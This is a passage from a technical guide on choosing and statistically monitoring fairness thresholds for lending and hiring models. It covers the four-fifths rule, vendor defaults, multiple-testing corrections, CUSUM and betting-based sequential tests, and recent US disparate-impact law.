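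The agencies preferred a ratio to a significance test because a test on a small sample often fails to confirm even a large real difference. That is a good reason to use a ratio for employers who hire few people, but it does not explain why the limit should be 80% rather than 75% or 85%.

The lender has the opposite problem, since 2,000 decisions a week are enough to detect modest gaps. Its usual ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule even though the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.9). Under the Guidelines' reasoning, the next question would be whether the gap matters in practice. If the lender approved group B at group A's rate, group B would receive 32 more loans a week, or about 1,660 a year, which is hard to call trivial.

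Statistical significance alone would also make a poor threshold. Over a full year of decisions, a gap of one percentage point (50% against 49%) would be significant, with z at about 2.6. Significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, so the lender still has to decide how large a real gap it will accept.

Two other parts of the Guidelines are poorly suited to modern monitoring. Employers normally have to examine the separate stages of a hiring process only if the whole process for that job shows adverse impact. They also don't have to compare combinations such as Black women and white men, because the agencies thought that a neutral procedure without adverse impact on either sex or any ethnic group was unlikely to disadvantage a combination of them. That assumption can be wrong, as in the earlier example where every sex and every ethnic group has a 50% approval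 rate but some combinations have a 40% rate.

### The numbers in monitoring software

The Guidelines cover employment decisions, but software companies have applied the 0.8 threshold in other fields. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a product that builds models automatically and tests them before launch. By default, it flags an impact ratio below 0.8. It also treats a ratio above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8) as biased, so the test can detect bias against either group. In IBM's example, an insurer approves 80% of men's claims and 60% of women's. The ratio is 0.75, so IBM considers the model biased, but it does not explain why 0.8 is the right limit for insurance claims. In hiring, the agencies that wrote the rule would have treated the same ratio as a reason to ask the employer for evidence.

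| Product | What it compares | Number in the documentation | Status of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AutoAI | Ratio of favourable outcomes | Below 0.8 or above 1.25 | Default |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Difference in favourable predictions | Outside −0.1 to 0.1 | Example |
| DataRobot | A figure the customer chooses | None | Customer decides |
| Databricks | Several differences between groups | None | Customer decides |

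Amazon's range of −0.1 to 0.1 matches a convention among researchers, who often treat a difference of less than 0.1 as acceptable. The range has even less support than the four-fifths rule, and AWS presents it only as an illustration. The two limits agree when the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, because four-fifths of 50% is 40%, which is 0.1 lower. At other rates they differ, so a customer who switches from one to the other may unintentionally change which groups trigger an alert.

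The lender's ordinary week passes both limits. The week after the broker's advertising campaign, with approval rates of 50% and 38%, fails both. In the week when the lender raised its cut-off, the rates were 45% and 35%, so the ratio of 0.78 fails IBM's test, while the gap of 10 points is exactly on the edge of Amazon's range.

DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* describes two layers of limits. The customer first chooses a fairness metric and its threshold. The software then counts how many protected features, such as sex or age, have fallen below that threshold, and sends a notification when the count exceeds a second limit. This second limit defaults to 1 for "At Risk" and 2 for "Failing". Taken literally, these defaults mean that a lender monitoring only sex would never receive a notification, because its count could never exceed 1. Testing the defaults on a deliberately biased batch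 of decisions before relying on them would show whether notifications are sent.

A change to DataRobot's notification limits applies to the model's entire history. If the lender relaxes a limit in June, the fairness charts for March will use the new limit, and a week that failed under the old one may appear as a pass. The lender should therefore log every threshold with its start date, reason and approver.

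Databricks lets its customers choose the alert threshold. Its *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* explains how to compare one group with everyone else, such as people under 25 with older people, and how to alert on-call staff when a figure passes "some threshold". This avoids giving an arbitrary number false authority, but a customer in a hurry will probably copy 0.8 or 0.1 from somewhere else.

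### Ratios, differences and refusals

The same decisions can look fair or unfair depending on whether the lender subtracts the groups' rates or divides them, and on whether it counts approvals or refusals. The table applies four calculations to three products. An odds ratio compares approvals per refusal in each group.

| Approval rates | Gap | Ratio of approvals (B ÷ A) | Ratio of refusals (B ÷ A) | Odds ratio (A ÷ B) |
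|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 98%, B 95% | 3 points | 0.97 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| A 50%, B 42% | 8 points | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| A 5%, B 3.5% | 1.5 points | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

A 10-point limit on the gap flags none of these products. The four-fifths rule flags only the last. A limit of 1.25 on the ratio of refusal rates flags only the first, where the lender refuses 2% of group A and 5% of group B.

The agencies knew about this problem. In another of their examples, a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 passes the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the national figures behind the example are large enough to rule out coincidence. A monitoring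 system that checks only whether the ratio is below 0.8 omits these further checks.

The four-fifths rule allows a group's selection rate to fall below the highest group's rate by up to a fifth of that rate. If a lender approves 5% of group A, group B's rate can be at most 1 percentage point lower. If it approves 98% of group A, group B's rate can be up to 19.6 points lower. The lender would then pass while refusing 2% of group A and 21.6% of group B, which makes group B's applicants almost eleven times as likely to be refused.

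A lender that approves most applicants should therefore compare refusal rates. The same applies to content moderation. If a platform removes 1% of one group's posts and 2% of another's, the ratio for posts that stay up is 0.99, although the second group loses posts twice as often. For a job with hundreds of applicants and one vacancy, selection rates are more informative because nearly everyone is turned down.

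A ratio of refusals is unstable when refusals are rare. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 2 refusals against 5 also gives a ratio of 2.5, but the difference is three people. An odds ratio can be calculated from either approvals or refusals, because switching between them only inverts it. But few managers will know what an odds ratio of 1.38 means. A count is easier to act on. In the lender's ordinary week, group B receives 32 fewer approvals than it would at group A's rate, and a dashboard can show that number beside whichever metric has the threshold.

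### Ways to choose a threshold

A threshold set by law is the easiest to defend, because the lender can point to the authority that chose it. But laws rarely set one, and a threshold borrowed from another field only appears to have legal backing.

The lender can instead pick a fixed limit, such as 10 points for every product. Staff can understand it, and managers can't easily loosen it after a bad week. But the same limit has very different consequences for a mortgage granted to one applicant in ten and an overdraft granted to nearly everyone.

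Another approach is to measure the distance from a baseline. AWS provides a sample that creates such a baseline for comparison with later bias. If the lender's gap was 8 points at launch, the lender could set an alert for when the gap moves by more than 4 points. This is a good way to catch a broken data feed, but it treats the launch gap as normal, so if 8 points was already unfair, the alert won't show it. A lender that resets the baseline with each new model could also let the gap grow from 8 points to 11, then 14, then 17, without triggering an alert. Keeping the original baseline or adding an absolute ceiling prevents this.

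A more principled method weighs the harm of missing a disparity against the cost of investigating it. If group B's gap widens by g, group B loses n × g approvals a week, where n is its number of weekly applicants. An investigation is worth its cost C when the expected harm it prevents is larger, which happens when

g > C ÷ (n × w × v × p)

Here w is the number of weeks the problem would otherwise last, v is the harm done by each lost approval, and p is the chance that the investigation finds a cause the lender can remove. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000, group B has 400 applicants a week, w is 10, v is $500 and p is 25%. The lender should then investigate when the gap widens by more than 4 points, from 8 to above 12. If group B had 4,000 applicants a week, the threshold would be 0.4 points. That is smaller than the margin of error of a weekly figure with that many applicants (about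 1.7 points), so the lender would need a longer monitoring window to apply it.

This calculation needs a value for v, which nobody knows. The lender pays for the investigation but applicants suffer the harm of a lost approval, so a lender that counted only its own lost profit might set v at $50. The formula would then allow the gap to widen by 40 points. The calculation also treats p as constant, although a larger gap is more likely to have a cause worth finding. But a fixed limit also implies a value for v. With the other figures unchanged, the lender's present threshold of 10 points, which is 2 above its usual gap, implies that each lost approval does $1,000 of harm. Writing down the value of v at least lets other people challenge it.

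Applicants and the groups that represent them can help set the threshold and choose which figure to watch. They may care more about who is refused a basic account than about the average gap across all products. The people who come to a meeting won't always represent those the decisions affect, and asking them for a fair percentage is unlikely to produce a useful answer. The lender could instead explain that with a 10-point threshold, group B could receive up to 40 fewer approvals a week than it would at group A's rate before anyone had to investigate. Sometimes the party helping to set a threshold has legal power, as the US Justice Department did when it negotiated targets for Meta's housing advertisements.

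This lender could sensibly combine a baseline limit for sudden changes with a fixed ceiling for the gap itself. It should set both before it sees the figures they will apply to. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the gap is 11 points could argue for a ceiling of 12.

Any threshold is arbitrary, since a gap of 9.9 points is no fairer than one of 10.1. This is a strong argument against treating the threshold as a definition of fairness, but a weaker one against using it to decide when someone must look. Staff have limited time and will draw a line somewhere, and they can still investigate a gap of 9.9.

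### Landing just inside the limit

People who know the limit can aim for it. In the week after the broker's campaign, the lender approved 800 of 1,600 applicants from group A and 152 of 400 from group B, a ratio of 0.76. There are several ways to bring the ratio up to 0.80:

- approve 8 more applicants from group B, so that its rate rises to 40%
- refuse 40 more applicants from group A, so that its rate falls to 47.5%
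- persuade 20 of the group B applicants it would refuse to withdraw first, so that it counts 152 approvals out of 380

The second option helps nobody in group B, and the third leaves 20 people without a loan or a formal refusal. The ratio fell because more of group B's applicants came through the broker, and none of the options addresses that. The third also exploits the Guidelines' definition of an applicant, which excludes people who withdraw voluntarily. The agencies partly closed this loophole by allowing a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group more than others.

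Software can do the same thing without anyone intending it. IBM's AutoAI can search for a model that scores well on accuracy and fairness together. If a model's impact ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11, its combined score is its accuracy. Outside that range, the score falls. The search will therefore choose a model with a ratio of 0.91 over one with a ratio of 1.00 that is even slightly less accurate. IBM's design does leave some room for error, since 0.9 is stricter than the 0.8 at which the product flags bias.

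That margin is useful after launch. The lender's weekly impact ratio varies by chance by about 0.05 in either direction. If a developer tunes a model to a true ratio of exactly 0.80, about half of its weekly figures will fall below the limit, and investigating them will cost more than a wider margin would have. Aiming just inside the limit works much better for a yearly audit, which the developer has to pass only once.

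Chance variation also helps expose manipulation of live decisions. If the weekly ratio stays between 0.80 and 0.82 for two months, someone is probably adjusting decisions to meet the threshold. The lender can make manipulation harder by monitoring approval rates, refusals and withdrawals alongside the ratio, and by giving control of the threshold to someone outside the team that builds the model. Keeping the threshold secret from developers might also help, but then they couldn't design for it, and applicants couldn't judge whether it was reasonable.

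### The dispute over disparate impact in US law

A legal dispute now centres on the possibility that employers will adjust decisions to reach a number. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority. On 9 June 2026, after a request from the EEOC's chair, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the EEOC's guidelines, according to Jackson Lewis. In *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the department announced its conclusion that the guidelines are unconstitutional and had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The department and three other agencies had adopted the guidelines in 1978.

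CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* quotes the main argument, that such liability tends to "incent — and even coerce" employers to make decisions based on race. An employer who fears a lawsuit over a ratio of 0.76 might hire by race until the ratio reaches 0.80. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC until 2025, rejects this argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer can keep a requirement that is truly related to the job if no less discriminatory alternative exists. To show what the law can achieve, Burrows cites a 2021 case in which the EEOC obtained relief for women a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women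 had already done the work successfully.

The law gives employers a defence, but proving that a test is valid costs money, and some employers may find it cheaper to adjust their numbers. How often they do so is an empirical question. The safest monitoring design has an alert trigger a search for the cause, and never an automatic change in the decisions for one group.

The DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend Title VII or remove individuals' right to sue under federal or state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

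The Guidelines may not last much longer. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The firm cautions that such dates are aspirational. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's plan would not bind the other agencies that apply the Guidelines.

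If the EEOC goes ahead, employers will lose the official method for proving that a test is valid, but they will still need to prove it when someone sues. Ogletree Deakins advises them to keep analysing their hiring data and to retain the records. The EEOC plans to abolish the Guidelines' record-keeping duties through a separate proposal, which must first go through public comment. Those duties remain for now, and DirectEmployers (2026) reported that the government had renewed its approval for them until June 2029. Under the existing text, if an employer keeps no such records and employs fewer people from a group than the local labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

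None of this applies directly to the lender, because Title VII covers employment. Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, lost its disparate-impact provisions in July 2026.

### Laws that require figures but set no limit

Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software in New York City, sets no minimum for the impact ratios that employers must publish. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination claim.

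For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring its duty. Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, so that figure evidently mattered even though the law sets no pass mark. The tools may really have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them.

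Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

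Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring, but it set no numerical limit. Legislators have revisited the law more than once, and in 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Lenders in Colorado should check the current text before relying on a summary of the 2024 version.

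The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold either. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and leaves them to judge how large a difference is too large. A European lender that keeps its software's default threshold of 0.8 is applying an American rule of thumb about hiring, and will need its own reasons for doing so if a regulator asks.

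## Alerts based on a single period of data

The simplest alert rule compares only the current week's figure with the threshold. Under the four-fifths rule, the monitoring system would alert staff whenever that week's impact ratio was below 0.8.

### How often chance triggers a plain limit

Suppose the lender's true approval rates stay at 50% for group A and 42% for group B. The true ratio is then always 0.84, so every alert is a false alarm. The measured rates still vary because different people apply each week. The ratio is below 0.8 whenever this difference is negative:

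D = group B's measured rate − 0.8 × group A's measured rate

On average, D is 0.42 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.02. Its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 400 + 0.8² × 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 1,600) = 0.0266

D is therefore negative when it falls more than 0.75 standard deviations (0.02 ÷ 0.0266) below its average. If D follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this happens about 23% of the time, so the lender would get about 12 false alarms a year.

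False alerts are more common when groups are small. Suppose a branch has 160 applicants from group A and 40 from group B each week, and its true approval rate is 50% for both. D, group B's observed approval rate minus 80% of group A's, then averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.085, and is negative in about 12% of weeks. In roughly another 9% of weeks, the alert fires because group A's rate is below 80% of group B's. The branch therefore gets an alert about one week in five, even though its true approval rate is the same for both groups.

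The rule also misses real violations. If group B's true approval rate fell to 38%, the true ratio would be 0.76, but the measured ratio would still be 0.8 or higher in about 22% of weeks. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published soon after the US hiring guidelines that contain the rule, calculated that it can often produce large errors of both kinds. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated hiring from pools of 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority. When employers selected few people, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, points out that ignoring sampling error makes the rule easy to enforce but also easy to trigger with small samples.

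Adding a significance test helps the branch but not the lender. At the branch, a gap must reach about 17 points to be significant, so false alarms against group B fall from 12% of weeks to about 2.5%. At the lender, any gap large enough to break the four-fifths rule is already significant, so its false alarms stay at 23%. The lender already knows there is a gap, so it needs to test whether the gap exceeds the threshold.

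### Amazon's interval rule

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, the bias-checking part of Amazon's monitoring product, uses a test of this kind. AWS describes a plain range check as "somewhat noisy" because a window may contain very few decisions. Clarify therefore calculates a bootstrap confidence interval:

1. The software draws records at random from the window, putting each one back so that it can be drawn again, and recalculates the gap.
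2. It repeats this several times and measures how much the results vary.
3. It uses this variation to build an interval around the measured gap that should contain the true gap with high probability.
4. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

AWS does not state the confidence level, and its *Parameters to Monitor Bias Drift* lists no setting for confidence level or minimum sample size. The calculations here assume 95%, so the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the measured gap.

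Suppose the allowed range is −10 to 10 points and the true gap is 15, with approval rates of 50% and 35%. At the lender, the interval extends about 5.3 points either side of the measured gap, so the measured gap must exceed 15.3 points to trigger an alert, which happens in about 46% of weeks. At the branch, the interval extends 16.7 points either side, so the measured gap must exceed 26.7 points, which happens in only about 9% of weeks.

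The table compares this rule with a plain limit of 10 points, using the same normal approximation as before. Alerts in the first two rows are false alarms, and those in the last row are correct.

| True gap | Lender, plain limit | Lender, interval rule | Branch, plain limit | Branch, interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | under 0.1% of weeks | almost never | 26% | 0.2% |
| 8 points | 23% | 0.4% | 43% | 1.4% |
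| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 72% | 9% |

The interval rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it gives small groups much less protection. With a true gap of 15 points, the lender would wait about two weeks on average for the first alert, and the branch would wait nearly three months.

Amazon's own tests were more encouraging. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* describes an experiment on census income data with a true gap of 19.9 points. With about 2,000 records, the rule was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the limit was either 21.9 points or zero, and slightly less often when the limit was 10.9. These were fairly easy cases, since the gap was at least 9 points over the limit whenever an alert was due, compared with 5 in the lender's example.

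Based on these results, Amazon set the bootstrap sample size to 200 and the number of repetitions to five. Five repetitions give a poor estimate of the variation, typically off by about a third. The sample size could matter more, because if the software draws only 200 records even when 2,000 are available, the lender's interval will be as wide as the branch's, and the lender will almost never be alerted to a 15-point gap.

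According to another page of AWS's documentation, *Bias Drift Violations*, the software instead logs a violation whenever a figure is further from zero than its baseline value. That page doesn't mention an interval. If the lender's baseline were 8 points and its true gap stayed at 8, about half of its weekly figures would exceed the baseline by chance. Customers who still use the product should run it on data with a known gap to find out which rule it applies.

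### Testing every week and every group

A 5% test gives a false alarm in at most 5% of windows when there is no violation. This sounds strict, but the lender repeats the test every week. If the weeks are independent and the false-alarm rate is the full 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The lender should expect between two and three false alarms a year. Even the interval rule, with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each week, would give it a false alarm in about one year in six.

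Each additional group, metric or model increases the number of tests. A lender that compares five groups on four metrics for each of three models runs 60 tests a week. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender should expect three false alarms a week, or 156 a year. Tests on the same applicants are related, so false alarms will tend to occur in clusters, but their expected number stays the same.

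Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. The example in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Bias Monitor for Batch Transform* schedules an hourly job that calculates all of the software's bias metrics on a demonstration batch of 334 records. A test at the 5% significance level, run every hour, would produce up to 438 false alarms a year for each metric.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a permitted rate of 5% and 60 tests in a week, each test uses 0.05 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.083%, and the probability of any false alarm that week is at most 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends the correction when membership of one group is independent of membership of another, but the 5% limit holds even when the tests are related.

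The correction makes real gaps much harder to detect. In a single test at the 5% level of whether group B's gap exceeds 10 points, the measured gap has to reach about 14.4 points to trigger an alert. If the true gap is 15 points, the lender detects it in 58% of weeks. With the correction for 60 tests, the measured gap has to reach about 18.5 points, and the lender detects the same true gap in only 10% of weeks.

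The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used in their hiring study, is less strict because it limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the alerts. Each test first produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true gap were exactly at the threshold. The software ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with

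rank × permitted share of false alarms ÷ number of tests

It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. Suppose the lender runs ten tests and permits a 5% share of false alarms. The table shows the five smallest p-values, and the other five are above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
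| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

Without a correction, the lender would flag all five. Bonferroni, which applies a limit of 0.005 to every test, would flag only the first.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this weaker guarantee is enough for flagging groups, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model treats it well. That seems right for a monitoring system if each alert only starts an investigation.

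The choice of correction can change a study's conclusions. Before correction, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in 46 of 748 positions, or 6.1%. About six remained after correction, though some of the roughly 40 that dropped out may have had real gaps. They note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcing the law, since the EEOC can choose to investigate individual employers. An employer can't dismiss a gap in its own hiring on the grounds that a researcher also tested 747 other positions.

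Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, measured this trade-off in simulations. They designed separate tests for certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, and for screening for early signs of one, where missing a gap is worse. They applied these tests to 26 groups of about 38 people, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction with the aim of keeping the average share of false flags to 5%. In one setting, half of the groups exceeded the limit by the same amount. The certification test found 19% of them, and on average 4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive screening test found 58%, with 16% of its flags false. When every group was exactly at the limit, that screening test falsely flagged at least one group in 90% of the simulated audits, compared with 5% for the certification test. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction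 did not meet its 5% target for the screening test.

The lender can avoid much of this loss by running fewer tests. It could choose two or three figures in advance for immediate alerts, such as the selection-rate gap for each main product, and move the other comparisons to a monthly list, where it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Methods that accumulate evidence from week to week can also detect persistent gaps that single-week tests miss.

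### How much data a test needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of decisions needed to show that a gap exceeds a limit:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V_A ÷ s + V_B ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ (true gap − limit)²

V is a group's approval rate multiplied by its refusal rate, and s is the share of applicants from group A. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a true gap of 15 points, a limit of 10 and the lender's 80/20 split between groups,

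n = 7.85 × (0.25 ÷ 0.8 + 0.2275 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 4,550

The lender makes that many decisions in just over two weeks, and the branch in about 23 weeks. Detecting smaller violations takes far more data. To detect a true gap of 11 points, the lender would need about 118,000 decisions, more than it makes in a year.

An auditor who can choose whose applications to test needs fewer of them than a monitoring system, which has to use whoever applied. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient sample divides people between groups in proportion to how much the figure varies within each group. Here that means about 3,000 applications in total, split nearly equally between the two groups. Comparing error rates usually takes more data than comparing selection rates. In Singh and colleagues' example, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people.

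Fixed minimums, such as 30 people per group, prevent the worst mistakes but don't make a test informative. With 30 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 25 points. It is more useful to calculate the smallest gap that the data would probably reveal. Under the interval rule, the true gap would have to be about 17 points at the lender and 31 at the branch to give an 80% chance of an alert in a given week. If the branch approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the chance of an alert that week would still be below 80%.

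Roy and colleagues' results on synthetic patient data for 16 diseases show that whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the size of the groups as well as the size of the gap. The average gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, and it was not significant for any disease. But the smallest gap the test could reliably detect between those groups was 33 points, so this is only weak evidence that the model treated age groups equally. The gap between racial groups averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases. The gap between people with and without secure access to food was smaller, at 19 points, but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease in question, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group.

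### Separating "no alert" from "not enough data"

When Clarify's interval overlaps the allowed range, AWS takes this to mean that the true figure is probably within the range, which is wrong for small samples. If the branch measures a gap of 20 points, its interval runs from about 4 to 36. This overlaps the allowed range, so Clarify sends no alert, even though the best estimate is twice the limit.

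Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test, so that a model counts as unfair until the data show that its gap is within the limit. The lender would fail this test in most ordinary weeks, because a measured gap of 8 points has an interval from 2.6 to 13.4. It can use both tests together and report one of four results:

| Result | Condition | Example with a limit of 10 points |
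|---|---|---|
| Alert | The whole interval is outside the allowed range | Lender, one week: 17 points, interval 12 to 22 |
| Within the limit | The whole interval is inside the range | Lender, one quarter: 8 points, interval 6.5 to 9.5 |
| Undecided | The interval crosses a limit | Branch, one week: 20 points, interval 4 to 36 |
| Not measured | There is no figure | No applicants from group B, or no group data |

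When a result is undecided, the lender needs more data, which it usually gets by lengthening the window. A missing figure may mean that something has broken, so the lender needs to check.

Alerting software can hide missing figures. Clarify sends its results to CloudWatch, Amazon's general alarm service, but it does not publish null values, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. If nobody from group B applies, the gap can't be calculated and CloudWatch receives nothing. The alarm's response then depends on a setting described in AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data*. One option, "notBreaching", counts missing data as good. An engineer might choose it to stop unnecessary notifications, but a broken group-data feed would then look like weeks of fair results.

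By default, the alarm changes to a separate INSUFFICIENT_DATA state when it has too few data points, according to AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*. That page recommends the default for metrics that should always report data, which fits a weekly fairness figure. But CloudWatch counts each published figure as one data point, however few decisions went into it. A gap calculated from six applicants would count as sufficient data, so the lender has to check the number of applicants in each group before sending the figure to the alarm.

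## Alerts that accumulate evidence over time

Suppose the lender's true gap is 12 points and its threshold is 10. Under the interval rule, an alert requires a measured gap above about 15.3 points in a single week, which happens in about 11% of weeks. In most other weeks the lender measures a gap of about 11 or 13 points, gets no alert, and starts the next week's check from scratch. One such week is weak evidence, but eight in a row that average 12 points are enough to rule out a true gap of 10. To use that evidence, a monitoring system has to carry information over from one week to the next.

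### CUSUM: a running total of the excess

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds a limit. Narla uses it in the last stage of FAPE, a framework for testing the fairness of deployed models. The standard formula, with Narla's settings, is

new total = max(0, old total + this week's gap − 0.11)

The 0.11 is the limit of 0.10 plus a slack of 0.01, which stops trivial excesses from adding up. The monitor sends an alert when the total passes 0.10. If the gap stays at 0.15, the total grows by 0.04 each week and triggers an alert in the third week, when it reaches 0.12.

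Real figures are less steady. If the lender measures weekly gaps of 12, 14, 9, 15, 14 and 15 points, the total goes 1, 4, 2, 6, 9, 13, and the alert comes in the sixth week. The interval rule would not have triggered in any of these weeks. The 9-point week lowers the total but doesn't reset it to zero. Because the total can't fall below zero, a year of small gaps can't offset a later month of large ones.

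Narla tested this monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, using only simulated drift rather than drift observed in production. Narla first applied a correction meant to narrow each model's gap, then simulated a shift that moved the gap linearly 60% of the way back to its original size.

Nine of the corrected models still had gaps above 0.1 at launch, and CUSUM flagged them within two steps. Correction had reduced one of these gaps from 0.290 to 0.193, which a before-and-after audit would have recorded as a success. Five more models started within the limit and triggered alerts seven or eight steps into the shift. All five used the same law-school data, so they are closer to one result than to five independent ones. The remaining seven never triggered an alert. One of them reached a gap of about 0.13, which a plain limit of 0.1 would have caught, but the simulation ended before enough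 excess had accumulated to trigger CUSUM.

That miss shows the main weakness of CUSUM, which is that it reacts slowly when a gap is just over the limit. A steady gap of 12 points adds 1 point a week and takes 11 weeks to trigger an alert, while a steady gap of 10.5 points never triggers one.

The alert level also has to suit the amount of noise. At the lender's branch, with 200 applicants a week, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 9 points. A single week with a measured gap of 22 points would trigger an alert, and the branch would get between one and two false alarms a year even if its true gap were zero. That is far fewer than the about 13 a year from a plain 10-point limit, but the branch would need a higher alert level to match the lender's overall false-alarm rate.

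### Betting against a fair model

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents monitoring as a game in which an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. If the stake grows large, the gambler is probably right.

The monitor pairs one decision from group A with one from group B, in order of arrival. The two applicants don't have to be similar. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, d is A's result minus B's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. After each pair,

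new stake = old stake × (1 + λd)

where λ is the share of the stake that the gambler puts at risk. With λ = 0.16, a pair in which only A's applicant gets a loan raises the stake from 1 to 1.16. If the next pair goes the other way, the stake falls to 1.16 × 0.84 = 0.97. Pairs with the same result leave it unchanged. The monitor sends an alert when the stake reaches 20.

With the lender's usual approval rates of 50% and 42%, only A's applicant succeeds in 0.50 × 0.58 = 29% of pairs, and only B's in 0.50 × 0.42 = 21%. Because the stake multiplies, its typical growth depends on the average of its logarithm, which rises per pair by

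0.29 × ln 1.16 + 0.21 × ln 0.84 ≈ 0.0064

The stake has to grow by a factor of 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so this takes about 3.0 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 470 pairs. The lender can form 400 pairs a week, since group B has 400 applicants, so the alert comes after a little over a week on average. The standard deviation is about 380 pairs, so by chance some runs would take a few days and others more than two weeks.

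The best λ for these approval rates is 0.16, but the lender would not know the rates in advance. Betting too much can shrink the stake even when the bet is on the right group. With λ = 0.5, the stake would usually shrink despite the 8-point gap. Chugg and colleagues therefore start λ at zero and adjust it before each pair, based on the earlier pairs. A negative λ is a bet that group B does better. Because λ takes time to adjust, a real test would need more than 470 pairs.

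### Why constant checking does no harm

If the lender runs a 5% significance test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The betting test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the lender checks it after every decision.

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, d is as likely to be 1 as −1, so the expected stake stays at 1 whatever λ the gambler picks, as long as they pick it before seeing the result. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the expected stake would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers all the checks together, so the lender doesn't have to divide its 5% between them.

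The guarantee holds as long as both groups have the same chance of approval at each point, even if the applicants change from week to week.

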